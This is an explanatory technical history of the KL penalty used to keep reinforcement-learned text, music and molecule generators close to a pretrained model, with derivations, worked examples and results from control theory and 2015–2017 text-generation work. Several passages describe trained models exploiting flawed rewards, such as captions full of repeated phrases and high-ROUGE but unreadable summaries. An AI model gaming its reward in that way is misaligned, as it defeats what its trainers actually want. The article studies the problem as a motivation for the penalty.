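# The origins of KL control for fine-tuning sequence models before RLHF

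## Pretrained sequence models, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

For sequence models, KL control means training a generator of text, music or molecules to earn a high reward while keeping it close to the model it started from. The starting model has learned from data what ordinary sentences, melodies or molecules look like. Further training by reinforcement learning raises the reward but can also erase much of that learning, so the trainer subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the new model departs from the old one. The penalty measures this departure with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity in statistics.

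The KL penalty is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the most popular way of restraining RLHF training as of 2026, though many newer systems that train on checkable answers omit it. The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Control theorists studied the KL-penalized objective in the 2000s, and from 2016 researchers applied it to a melody generator, molecule design and chatbots. In 2019 OpenAI used it to fine-tune GPT-2, a text generator, from human preferences.

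### Sequence models and maximum-likelihood training

A sequence model builds its output one token at a time. A token is the unit the model works in: a word or part of a word in text, a note in a melody, a character in the notation that writes a molecule as a string. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The generator draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole sequence y is therefore a product:

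p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters so that the real next token, at each position in the training data, gets high probability. The loss at a position is minus the logarithm of that probability. A model that gives the real token probability 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 there, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs 4.6. (These are natural logarithms, and the unit is the nat.)

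This loss has no term for properties of the finished sequence. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual failures: text with correct spelling and some grammar that jumps from topic to topic, and melodies that wander without a theme. A programmer can often write a test for the missing property or ask people to judge it, and reinforcement learning can train a model on the resulting score.

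### Generation as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. When Jaques and colleagues apply this framework to sequence generation, the state is the string of tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the sequence model itself.

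Sequence generation is an unusual environment compared with a robot or a video game. Its transitions are deterministic, because the next state is just the old string with the chosen token added to the end. The reward usually arrives only once the sequence is complete, so all the token choices share a single reward. Lambert notes that many RLHF implementations treat the whole output as a single action for this reason, and that they do not discount later rewards relative to earlier ones.

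Two families of algorithm recur in the history of the penalty. Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. The trainer samples sequences from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters so that the better ones become more probable. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It follows the gradient

E over y from π of [ (R(y) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

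Here π is the policy, R(y) is the score of the sequence, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen token more probable. The baseline b is often the average score of the batch. Updates raise the probability of sequences that score above b and lower the probability of those that score below it. Subtracting b doesn't change the expected gradient, but it reduces the noise, which is otherwise severe because the gradient is estimated from a small sample of the sequences the policy could produce. The reward need not be differentiable, so it can come from a human rating or a chemistry program. But basic REINFORCE needs fresh samples from the current policy at every update.

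Q-learning instead estimates the worth of actions. Q(s, a) stands for the total future reward after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each observed step, with reward r and next state s′, the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards a better-informed one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

When the discount factor γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the rule to a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end and γ = 0.9. After one episode, the last step has an estimated value of 1. After the second, the step before it has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the first step has a value of 0.81. A reward at the end of a sequence spreads backwards in the same way to the tokens that made it possible. Because the rule uses a max,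 it can also learn from data from any source, including older policies or logs of another system. When a neural network replaces the table, the estimates can diverge because the network computes its own training targets. The usual remedies are to store past steps and train on them in random order, and to compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the network.

### KL divergence and its direction

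Write p for the pretrained prior, the frozen model from which training starts, and π for the policy under training. (Later papers call p the reference model.) The KL divergence of the policy from the prior is

KL(π‖p) = Σ over y of π(y) · log [ π(y) / p(y) ]

The KL divergence of the policy from the prior is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the log ratio of the policy's probability to the prior's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

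Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, to which the prior p gives probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A policy π that always produces C has a divergence KL(π‖p) of log(1/0.05), about 3.00 nats. A policy that never produces A, and keeps B and C in their old proportions (0.83 and 0.17), has a divergence of 1.20 nats. With the arguments swapped, KL(p‖π) is infinite for both policies, because it averages over samples from the prior, which produces A 70 per cent of the time, and neither policy ever produces A.

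The order of the distributions in the KL penalty, policy first and prior second, affects what the policy learns. The policy incurs only a finite penalty for dropping outputs, even very common ones, but a large one for often producing outputs that are rare under the prior. Maximum-likelihood training uses the opposite order, with the data first and the model second, so a pretrained model has to spread probability over everything in its data. The policy-first order, often called the reverse KL, is also convenient because it is averaged over the policy's own samples, which reinforcement learning already generates.

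For real sequences nobody can compute the sum. With 10,000 possible tokens and 20 positions it has 10⁸⁰ terms. But the probability of a sequence is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log ratio for a whole sequence is a sum of log ratios for its tokens:

KL(π‖p) = E over y from π of [ Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The trainer samples a sequence from the policy, runs it through both models, and adds up the differences in log probability across its tokens. Small shifts add up quickly. If the policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as probable as the prior does, the log ratio is 13.9 nats, and the whole sequence is about a million times as probable as under the prior.

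These estimates are noisy. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that a single log ratio is negative whenever the policy produces a sequence that was more probable under the prior than under the policy, even though the true divergence is never negative. They instead compute the divergence between the two next-token distributions exactly at each position along the sampled sequence, which keeps the average correct and never increases the variance.

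### The penalised objective

Training on reward alone maximises expected reward, E[r(y)]. If one output has the highest reward, the best policy produces that output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse can happen even with an accurate reward and good exploration. A story generator trained on a perfect measure of quality would still produce only one story. They concede that in translation or summarising one might want only the best output, though even there a spread of probabilities is useful for measuring uncertainty. A flawed reward makes the collapse worse, because the one remaining output may be one that exploits the scoring rule.

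The penalised objective adds a second term:

J(π) = E over y from π of [ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖p)

The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. When the model answers prompts, the same expression applies to each prompt separately. Jaques and colleagues write the objective as E[r]/c − KL, where c is the KL coefficient. This is J divided by c, so the best policy is the same.

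In the example, suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, and β = 1. The prior has an expected reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.40 and no KL penalty. A policy that always produces C, the highest-reward output, has a reward of 3 and a penalty of about 2.996, so it scores only 0.004 after the penalty, which is worse than the untrained prior.

The penalty splits into two parts with different effects:

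−KL(π‖p) = E over y from π of [ log p(y) ] + H(π)

The first part is an extra reward for each output, equal to its log probability under the prior. The second, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), is the entropy of the policy, which is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity as a lemma, which follows from writing the log of the ratio as a difference of logs.

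The log-prior part alone cannot prevent collapse. With β = 1, adding log p(y) to the reward gives totals of −0.36 for A, −0.39 for B and 0.004 for C. The three are now close together, but C is still highest, so a policy trained on these totals alone would produce C every time. With the entropy bonus included, the best policy produces C with a probability of only 0.42.

A programmer can put the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that, with fresh samples from the current policy, subtracting the sampled log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Differentiating the same log ratio directly as part of the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so training in effect has no penalty. When they fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters this second way, training became unstable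 at several settings of β.

### The optimal policy

The best policy under J has an exact formula, and the derivation takes a few lines. Write the objective as a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log ( π(y) / p(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / ( p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The denominator looks like a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their total, Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β), and define

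π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and the objective's maximum is β log Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in this form. Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and the reward as evidence.

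The optimal policy π* multiplies the prior's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio of any two outputs' probabilities under π* is therefore their ratio under the prior times exp(reward difference/β). At β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies this ratio by about 2.7, and three extra units multiply it by about 20.

Adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, so only reward differences matter. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as halving β. Without knowing the scale of the rewards, one therefore cannot compare β across two studies to tell which constrained its model more. Comparing the divergence in nats is safer, though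 it also grows with sequence length.

### A worked example

At β = 1 the weights p(y) exp(r(y)/β) are 0.70 for A, 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 for B, and 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00 for C. They sum to Z = 2.38, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. This policy has an expected reward of 1.55 and a KL divergence from the prior of 0.68 nats, so its objective is 0.87, compared with 0.40 for the prior and 0.004 for the policy that always produces C. Other values of β give the following optima.

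| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, no training | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.621 | 0.285 | 0.094 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 0 (reward alone) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 4, the policy barely changes. At β = 0.25, nearly all the probability is on C, and the result is hard to distinguish from that of training on reward alone.

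The difference between a weak penalty and none shows up when C is very unlikely to begin with. Suppose the prior probability of C is one in a million, as it might be for a string of gibberish that happens to score highly, and B's probability is raised to make up the difference. The reward-only objective still selects C every time, because it does not include p. With the penalty at β = 1, the optimum gives C a probability of about 13 in a million. Even at β = 0.25, it gives C less than 1 per cent and B about 95 per cent. But the factor is exponential in r/β, so a large enough reward or a small enough β will overcome any prior probability above zero.

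If the prior gives an output a probability of exactly zero, the factor multiplies zero, so the probability stays at zero whatever the output's reward. A policy that produced the output at all would have infinite divergence from the prior. In practice the networks give every token some positive probability, so strict zeros are rare, but outputs with vanishingly small probability are in nearly the same position. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to widen exploration in language-model training, presents this as the downside of the penalty's stability, since the policy can reweight what the prior already produces but has trouble reaching much beyond it.

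The same property means that if the prior gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. This rules out a probability of zero, but the optimum can still collapse onto a few outputs, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents this. At β = 0.25, every output in the table keeps a positive probability, but the model would produce C 998 times in 1,000.

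Many rewards only mark an output right or wrong, so several outputs can tie for the highest reward. If B and C both earn 1 and A earns 0, then always producing B, always producing C and any mixture of the two earn the same expected reward. The KL penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the prior restricted to the correct outputs, with their relative proportions unchanged. In this example, the limit is 0.83 for B and 0.17 for C, which is the policy that dropped A and had a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the prior.

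That result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a neural network of fixed size cannot. Training then minimises KL(π‖π*) over the policies the network can represent, and Dymetman argues that at small β this favours policies that concentrate their probability on a few correct outputs. In a toy case with five outputs, one policy was right 93 per cent of the time and kept almost exactly the desired proportions, while another was right 98 per cent of the time but badly distorted them. The second policy scores better on the objective when β is small enough.

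π* is also hard to reach. The formula gives the probability of a whole sequence, and its normaliser Z is a sum over every possible sequence, which Rafailov and colleagues note takes a lot of computation even to estimate. A generator has to produce its first token before the rest exist, so reaching π* requires knowing how much reward is still attainable after each choice. Control theorists worked out how to find the optimum step by step, for problems small enough to solve exactly, about a decade before anyone applied the idea to a pretrained sequence model.

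## KL control in control theory, 2006 to 2016

Optimal control theory deals with steering a partly random system, such as a robot arm or a machine that wears out, at the lowest expected cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the problem is the same as in reinforcement learning, except that the controller often knows the system's transition probabilities. The standard tool is the Bellman equation. It defines the cost-to-go v(x), which is the expected total cost from state x onwards if every later choice is the best one:

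v(x) = min over u of [ cost(x, u) + E v(x′) ]

Here u is the action and x′ is the next state. The equation is hard to solve because each state has its own minimum, which depends on the unknown cost-to-go of other states.

### Linearly solvable decision problems

In 2006 Emanuel Todorov found a class of problems for which the minimum has an exact formula. In his *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, a system has passive dynamics p(x′|x), the probabilities with which it moves when nobody controls it. The controller chooses new transition probabilities u(x′|x) directly, rather than choosing from a set of actions such as "left" and "right". At each state it incurs a state cost q(x) plus KL(u‖p), the divergence of its chosen probabilities from the passive ones. Transitions that are impossible under the passive dynamics stay impossible, so the controller can't jump straight to its goal.

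The smallest example in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) is a coin toss. Heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the coin is fair without control. Leaving it fair has an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time removes that cost but adds a KL cost of log 2, or 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the probability of heads is 0.27.

The general solution uses the same trick as the derivation of π* for whole sequences. With the KL cost written out, the Bellman equation is

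v(x) = q(x) + min over u of Σ u(x′|x) · [ log ( u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ) + v(x′) ]

Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the bracket becomes log [ u / (p·z) ]. Apart from a normalising constant, the sum is then a KL divergence between u and p·z, and it is smallest when u is proportional to p·z:

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) · z(x′) / Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′)

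The minimum itself equals −log Σ p(x′|x) z(x′). Putting that back and exponentiating both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′)

The equation no longer contains a minimum. Each z is a weighted sum of the z values of the possible next states, with known weights, so the whole problem is a system of linear equations. Todorov's method solves this system once, whereas policy iteration, a standard method, solves a similar system for every policy it tries. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method recovered all the shortest path lengths after rounding, about five times faster than dynamic programming. If later costs are discounted, however, the equation in z is no longer linear.

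Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the cost of an entire path as one KL divergence for the same class of problems. The best distribution over paths then has the same form as π*, with the passive dynamics as the prior and the negative cost as the reward. Finding the best control thus becomes a statistical inference problem, and approximate inference methods already existed for state spaces too large for exact methods.

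One of their examples shows the effect of the KL coefficient. Two hunters move on a five-by-five grid. Either can catch a hare alone, but it takes both to catch a stag, which is worth more. The passive dynamics are a random walk. When the coefficient is 10, each hunter goes for a hare. When it is 0.1, they depart further from the random walk to catch the stag together.

### Token generation as a linearly solvable problem

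Letting the controller set the transition probabilities at will is a strong assumption. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, objected that in most control problems no policy can produce the transitions the formula prescribes. In their grid-world test, a move succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent cannot raise that to 0.9. Todorov had acknowledged the restriction and proposed approximating ordinary problems with linearly solvable ones.

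Token generation meets the assumption exactly. Adding token a to string s always gives the string sa, so choosing probabilities for the next token is the same as choosing probabilities for the next state. Jaques and colleagues leave transition probabilities out of their equations for this reason. A later tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), explains more generally that this kind of control is equivalent to exact inference when the dynamics are deterministic, and to variational inference, an approximate form, when they are random.

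The pretrained prior takes the place of the passive dynamics. If the reward comes only at the end, an unfinished string has no state cost and the factor exp(−q) drops out. Then

z(y) = exp(r(y)/β) for a finished sequence y

z(s) = Σ p(a|s) · z(sa) for an unfinished string s

π*(a|s) = p(a|s) · z(sa) / z(s)

The optimal policy multiplies the prior probability of each token by the desirability z of the string it leads to, then normalises. Multiplying these token probabilities along a whole sequence cancels the intermediate z values and leaves the whole-sequence optimum, p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / z(empty string). Its normaliser Z is therefore the desirability of the empty string.

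Take sequences of two tokens. The prior gives the first token as A with a probability of 0.8 and B with 0.2, and after a B it gives each token 0.5. Only BB earns a reward, of 2, and β = 1. Working backwards:

- z(BB) = e² = 7.39, and every other finished sequence has z = 1.
- z(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7.39 = 4.19, and z(A) = 1.
- z(empty) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4.19 = 1.64.

The optimal probability of starting with B is 0.2 × 4.19 / 1.64, or about 0.51, up from 0.20 under the prior. After a B, the probability of another B is 0.5 × 7.39 / 4.19, or about 0.88, up from 0.50. After an A, the policy keeps the prior's probabilities because no continuation gives any reward. The probability of BB rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

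The first B has no reward of its own, but its probability rises because z(B) includes the reward that may follow. The log of z(B) is 1.43, the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that the policy can achieve after a B. This is more than 1, the prior's expected reward from that point, because the policy can still improve its choice of second token. It is less than 2 because that improvement adds a KL penalty.

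The backward calculation is infeasible for real text because every possible string needs its own z. But z can be estimated from samples, since unrolling the equation shows that z(s) is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over completions of s drawn from the prior. Todorov's Z-learning also uses samples, updating a running estimate of z from observed transitions. When both methods followed the same random policy, it learned as fast as Q-learning on a small grid world and faster on a larger one. Sampling from the prior works badly, however, when the rewarded outputs are rare. One sample in ten from this prior is BB, but a sequence with a prior probability of one in a million would almost never appear.

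### The choice of prior

In all these formulas p can be any distribution, but Todorov's passive dynamics are usually a random walk, or diffusion in continuous problems, and the KL divergence from them represents effort. For a system with Gaussian noise, Todorov shows that the divergence reduces to the square of the control force, scaled by the noise, which is a common measure of energy. The penalty here measures the actual effort of acting and doesn't protect anything the system has learned.

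Other researchers limited how far a policy could diverge from its previous version. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) worried that a policy update based on a few trials loses too much by dropping actions that happened to do badly, and settles early on a poor solution. They built on Bagnell and Schneider (2003), who had tied such losses to the KL divergence between old and new behaviour. The 2010 method maximises expected reward while keeping the divergence from the observed data within a limit ε, which sets the size of the step. When the method is used repeatedly, those data come from the previous policy. The new policy is the old one multiplied by the exponential of an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out, then normalised.

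*On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2012) penalizes KL divergence from the previous policy instead of limiting it. Each round finds the policy with the lowest sum of cost and KL divergence from the previous round's policy, then uses it as the new prior. Ψ-learning, the version that learns from sampled transitions, stores a number Ψ for each action in each state and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). It replaces Q-learning's maximum over next actions with a softened maximum, the log of the sum of the exponentials of their Ψ values.

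*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) brought the step limit to policy-gradient training. It caps the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one at a value δ, but puts the old policy first, the opposite order from KL control. The order may not matter much for small steps. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), the theorem behind TRPO, which guarantees that an update improves the policy, holds for either order.

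G-learning used a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, aimed it at a known flaw in Q-learning. The maximum over several noisy estimates tends to pick the one with the luckiest error, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overrated the item. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.5. G-learning replaces the maximum with

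β · log Σ ρ(a) · exp(G(a)/β)

where ρ is the prior and G(a) the estimated value of action a. With a uniform prior and β = 1, this averages less than 0.5 in the same example. A large β gives a plain average under the prior, and a β near zero gives back the maximum. Fox and colleagues start with a large β (their own symbol β is its inverse) and shrink it as data accumulate and the estimates improve. By the end the method is ordinary Q-learning.

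With a uniform prior, the log-prior part of the KL penalty is the same for every action, so only the entropy bonus has any effect. For text, this would reward variety without favouring English over gibberish. Fox and colleagues suggested a more informative prior, such as one that lowers the probability of moving into a wall, but warned that a wrong prior can slow learning. Their experiments used a uniform prior.

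### Small steps and total drift

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, count all of these methods as KL control. But a prior that moves with the policy doesn't do the job of a fixed one, as repeating the update shows. Start from a pretrained prior p and apply the penalty with coefficient β. The first optimum is proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β). If that policy becomes the next prior, the second optimum is proportional to p(y) exp(2r(y)/β), and after N rounds the policy is proportional to

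p(y) · exp(N · r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for a fixed prior with coefficient β/N, so every round weakens the hold of the original model.

In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, one round at β = 4 raises the probability of C, the highest-reward output, only from 0.05 to 0.094. Four rounds produce the policy in the table's β = 1 row, with C at 0.42. Sixteen produce the policy in the β = 0.25 row, with C at 0.998 and a divergence of 2.98 nats from the pretrained prior, yet no single round moves the policy more than about 0.05 nats from the previous one. If the prior were fixed, a second round at β = 4 would return the same policy as the first.

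Rawlik and colleagues prove the same thing for their method and present it as an advantage. As long as the starting policy gives every action some probability, the expected cost converges to that of the best policy without a penalty. In their bound on the average cost along the way, the term for the starting policy shrinks as 1/N. In Ψ-learning, the stored values of all suboptimal actions go to minus infinity, so in the limit the policy never takes them. This is desirable for a controller with a correct cost function, but when a text generator is trained on a flawed reward, the trainer can keep every update small and still end up with gibberish.

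The starting policy can still matter in practice. In a simulated table-tennis task, Peters and colleagues found that a policy with a success rate of about 24 per cent could stall at around 39 per cent, while better starting policies reached up to 59 per cent. The starting policy matters here because the search begins from it, not because the objective rewards the final policy for resembling it.

In Ψ-learning and G-learning, the KL term helped the learner reach an unpenalised optimum, because either the prior moved or the penalty faded. Todorov's penalty was permanent and his prior was fixed, but that prior described an uncontrolled system. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen came closer to sequence models in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014). To make control of a continuous system computable, they embedded KL control in hidden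 Markov models, a classical kind of sequence model, and applied it to robot movement. None of this work kept a deep sequence generator close to a fixed model learned from data. Jaques and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, nobody had used Ψ-learning or G-learning with deep or recurrent networks, or to improve a pretrained model. They adapted both methods to recurrent networks, using a network trained on real sequences as the fixed prior.

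## Reinforcement learning on text generators without a KL penalty, 2015 to 2017

Before Jaques and colleagues brought KL control to sequence models, researchers in translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue were already training pretrained generators by reinforcement learning. Most wanted higher scores on automatic measures of quality. To keep the output fluent, they relied on a good starting model, a gradual switch from maximising likelihood to maximising reward, or continued training on human-written text.

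### Why BLEU and ROUGE became rewards

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two weaknesses in maximum-likelihood training, one of which they called exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the real words before it, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. It was not trained to do this, so errors accumulate along the sentence.

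The other weakness is that the training loss and the evaluation measure different things. Researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the output's short word sequences (usually up to four words) also occur in a human reference translation. BLEU also penalises outputs that are too short. They scored summaries with ROUGE, one version of which, ROUGE-2, is the share of the reference's word pairs that the summary reproduces. Neither score is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training can't maximise it.

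Reinforcement learning addresses both problems, because the model trains on sequences it has sampled itself and the reward can be any number. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) gives the same two reasons for using it.

A simpler remedy for exposure bias was to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues objected that the model's words and the reference can become misaligned. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target word is "walk" again.

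### MIXER's gradual switch to reward

REINFORCE is unlikely to learn to generate text from a random start, because with about 10,000 possible words at each position, random sentences almost never earn a useful reward. Ranzato and colleagues never got it to converge this way. Maximum-likelihood training narrows the search, so that on one of their datasets a trained model was in effect choosing among about 50 words at each step.

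The MIXER method therefore begins with maximum-likelihood training, then phases in the reward from the end of the sentence backwards. The likelihood loss is first kept for all but the last two or three words, which are trained with REINFORCE. After some passes through the data, REINFORCE is extended to another two or three words, and so on. For a 15-word headline and steps of three, the likelihood loss covers the first 12 words, then 9, 6, 3 and finally none.

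On a scale of 0 to 100, MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on headline writing from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. But the gains depended on the choice of metric. A headline model trained on ROUGE had a BLEU of 5.80, lower than the 8.16 of the model trained on likelihood alone, while one trained on BLEU reached 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that models should be trained on the metric used to test them. The results also suggest that a higher score need not mean a better headline, but Ranzato and colleagues reported no human ratings to test this.

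By the end of MIXER's schedule the objective contains only the reward, so the policy loses nothing by moving away from the pretrained model.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, found MIXER very sensitive to its schedule and learning rate. They pretrained a captioner and then trained it on reward alone. They estimated the value of each word by having the model complete the caption several times from that point and averaging the scores.

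Reinforcement learning optimized the SPICE metric well enough to expose its flaws as a reward. SPICE checks whether a caption describes the right objects and relations but mostly ignores its wording, and training on it produced long captions full of repeated phrases. Liu and colleagues responded by adding CIDEr, which compares the wording with human captions, to the reward. Human raters strongly preferred the resulting captions to those from likelihood training. The new objective had no term to keep the policy near the pretrained model.

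### Pretrained starting points in translation and dialogue

A single score for a whole sentence doesn't show how much each word contributed. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much BLEU the translation would gain from that point on with each possible next word. The critic takes the reference translation as input, which is practical because the critic is used only in training. The translation model, or actor, is trained to give more probability to words with high predicted values.

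Bahdanau and colleagues first pretrained the actor by maximum likelihood, then froze it while the critic learned from its samples, and finally trained both, because neither can learn anything useful from the other when both are untrained. On a small German–English dataset, this raised BLEU from 25.82 to 27.27 when the model took the most probable word at each step. With beam search, which keeps several candidate translations open at once, BLEU rose only from 27.56 to 27.75.

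They also found that the actor tended to become deterministic, which made its gradient vanish. Adding some likelihood training helped and raised the two German–English scores to 27.49 and 28.53. The entropy bonus inside a KL penalty also discourages a policy from becoming deterministic.

For open-ended conversation, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote a reward by hand. Their chatbot, pretrained on film subtitles, often answered "I don't know" or fell into loops. They had two copies talk to each other for up to five turns and gave each reply the reward

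r = 0.25 · r₁ + 0.25 · r₂ + 0.5 · r₃

- r₁, ease of answering, is high when a pretrained model thinks the reply unlikely to draw one of eight stock dull responses.
- r₂, information flow, is high when the reply differs from the same speaker's previous turn.
- r₃, coherence, is the log probability per word of the reply given the conversation, plus the log probability per word of the previous turn given the reply. Two models trained on likelihood supply these probabilities.

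Li and colleagues included r₃ to prevent replies that earn a high reward but are ungrammatical or incoherent, which is also a reason for using a KL penalty. The first half of r₃ is the log-prior part of that penalty, divided by the length of the reply. r₃ lacks the penalty's entropy bonus, so the best policy under this reward still gives the same reply to a given input every time.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation" (2016) used policy gradients rather than Q-learning so that the pretrained model could be the starting policy. Q-values estimate future reward and can differ by orders of magnitude from the outputs of a likelihood-trained model, which makes its weights a poor starting point for Q-learning.

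The new model's simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 2.68 for the ordinary pretrained model and 3.40 for one tuned on coherence alone. Judges preferred its five-turn conversations to those of the coherence-tuned model in 72 per cent of cases and liked them less in 12 per cent. For single replies, they preferred the new model in 40 per cent of cases and the coherence-tuned model in 36 per cent. In some conversations the agents still cycled through the same questions about each other's name and age, because r₂ compares only consecutive turns. Li and colleagues conceded that no hand-written reward could cover every quality of a good conversation, and that rewards would ideally come from people.

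### Keeping the likelihood loss in the objective

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained the model on likelihood until it stopped improving. They then maximised a weighted sum of log-likelihood and expected reward. They included the likelihood term, with a weight of 0.017, to stabilise training. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a related overlap score as the reward.

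On English–French translation, this refinement raised the BLEU of an eight-model ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, who scored translations from 0 to 6, gave an average of 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after. Wu and colleagues noted that the 500 rated sentences might be too few to reveal a small improvement, or that BLEU might not match what people value. They didn't use reinforcement learning in their experiments on Google's production data. They also reported no run trained on reward alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the likelihood term protected quality.

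Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did make that comparison. They trained a summariser on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each with a reference summary. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, even if other words come in between.

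The reinforcement learning method came from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016), which had used it to raise the best captioning result on CIDEr from 104.9 to 114.7. The method is REINFORCE, with the score of the output the model produces when it always picks the most probable word as the baseline.

Paulus and colleagues suspected that a model could raise its ROUGE score without becoming more readable. They expected the likelihood loss to help because it trains the model to predict natural text, and so they combined the two losses:

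L = γ · L(reward) + (1 − γ) · L(likelihood), with γ = 0.9984

The weight of 0.0016 on likelihood is a poor guide to the relative influence of the losses, because they are on different scales. The human evaluation used 100 test articles, and five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
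| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

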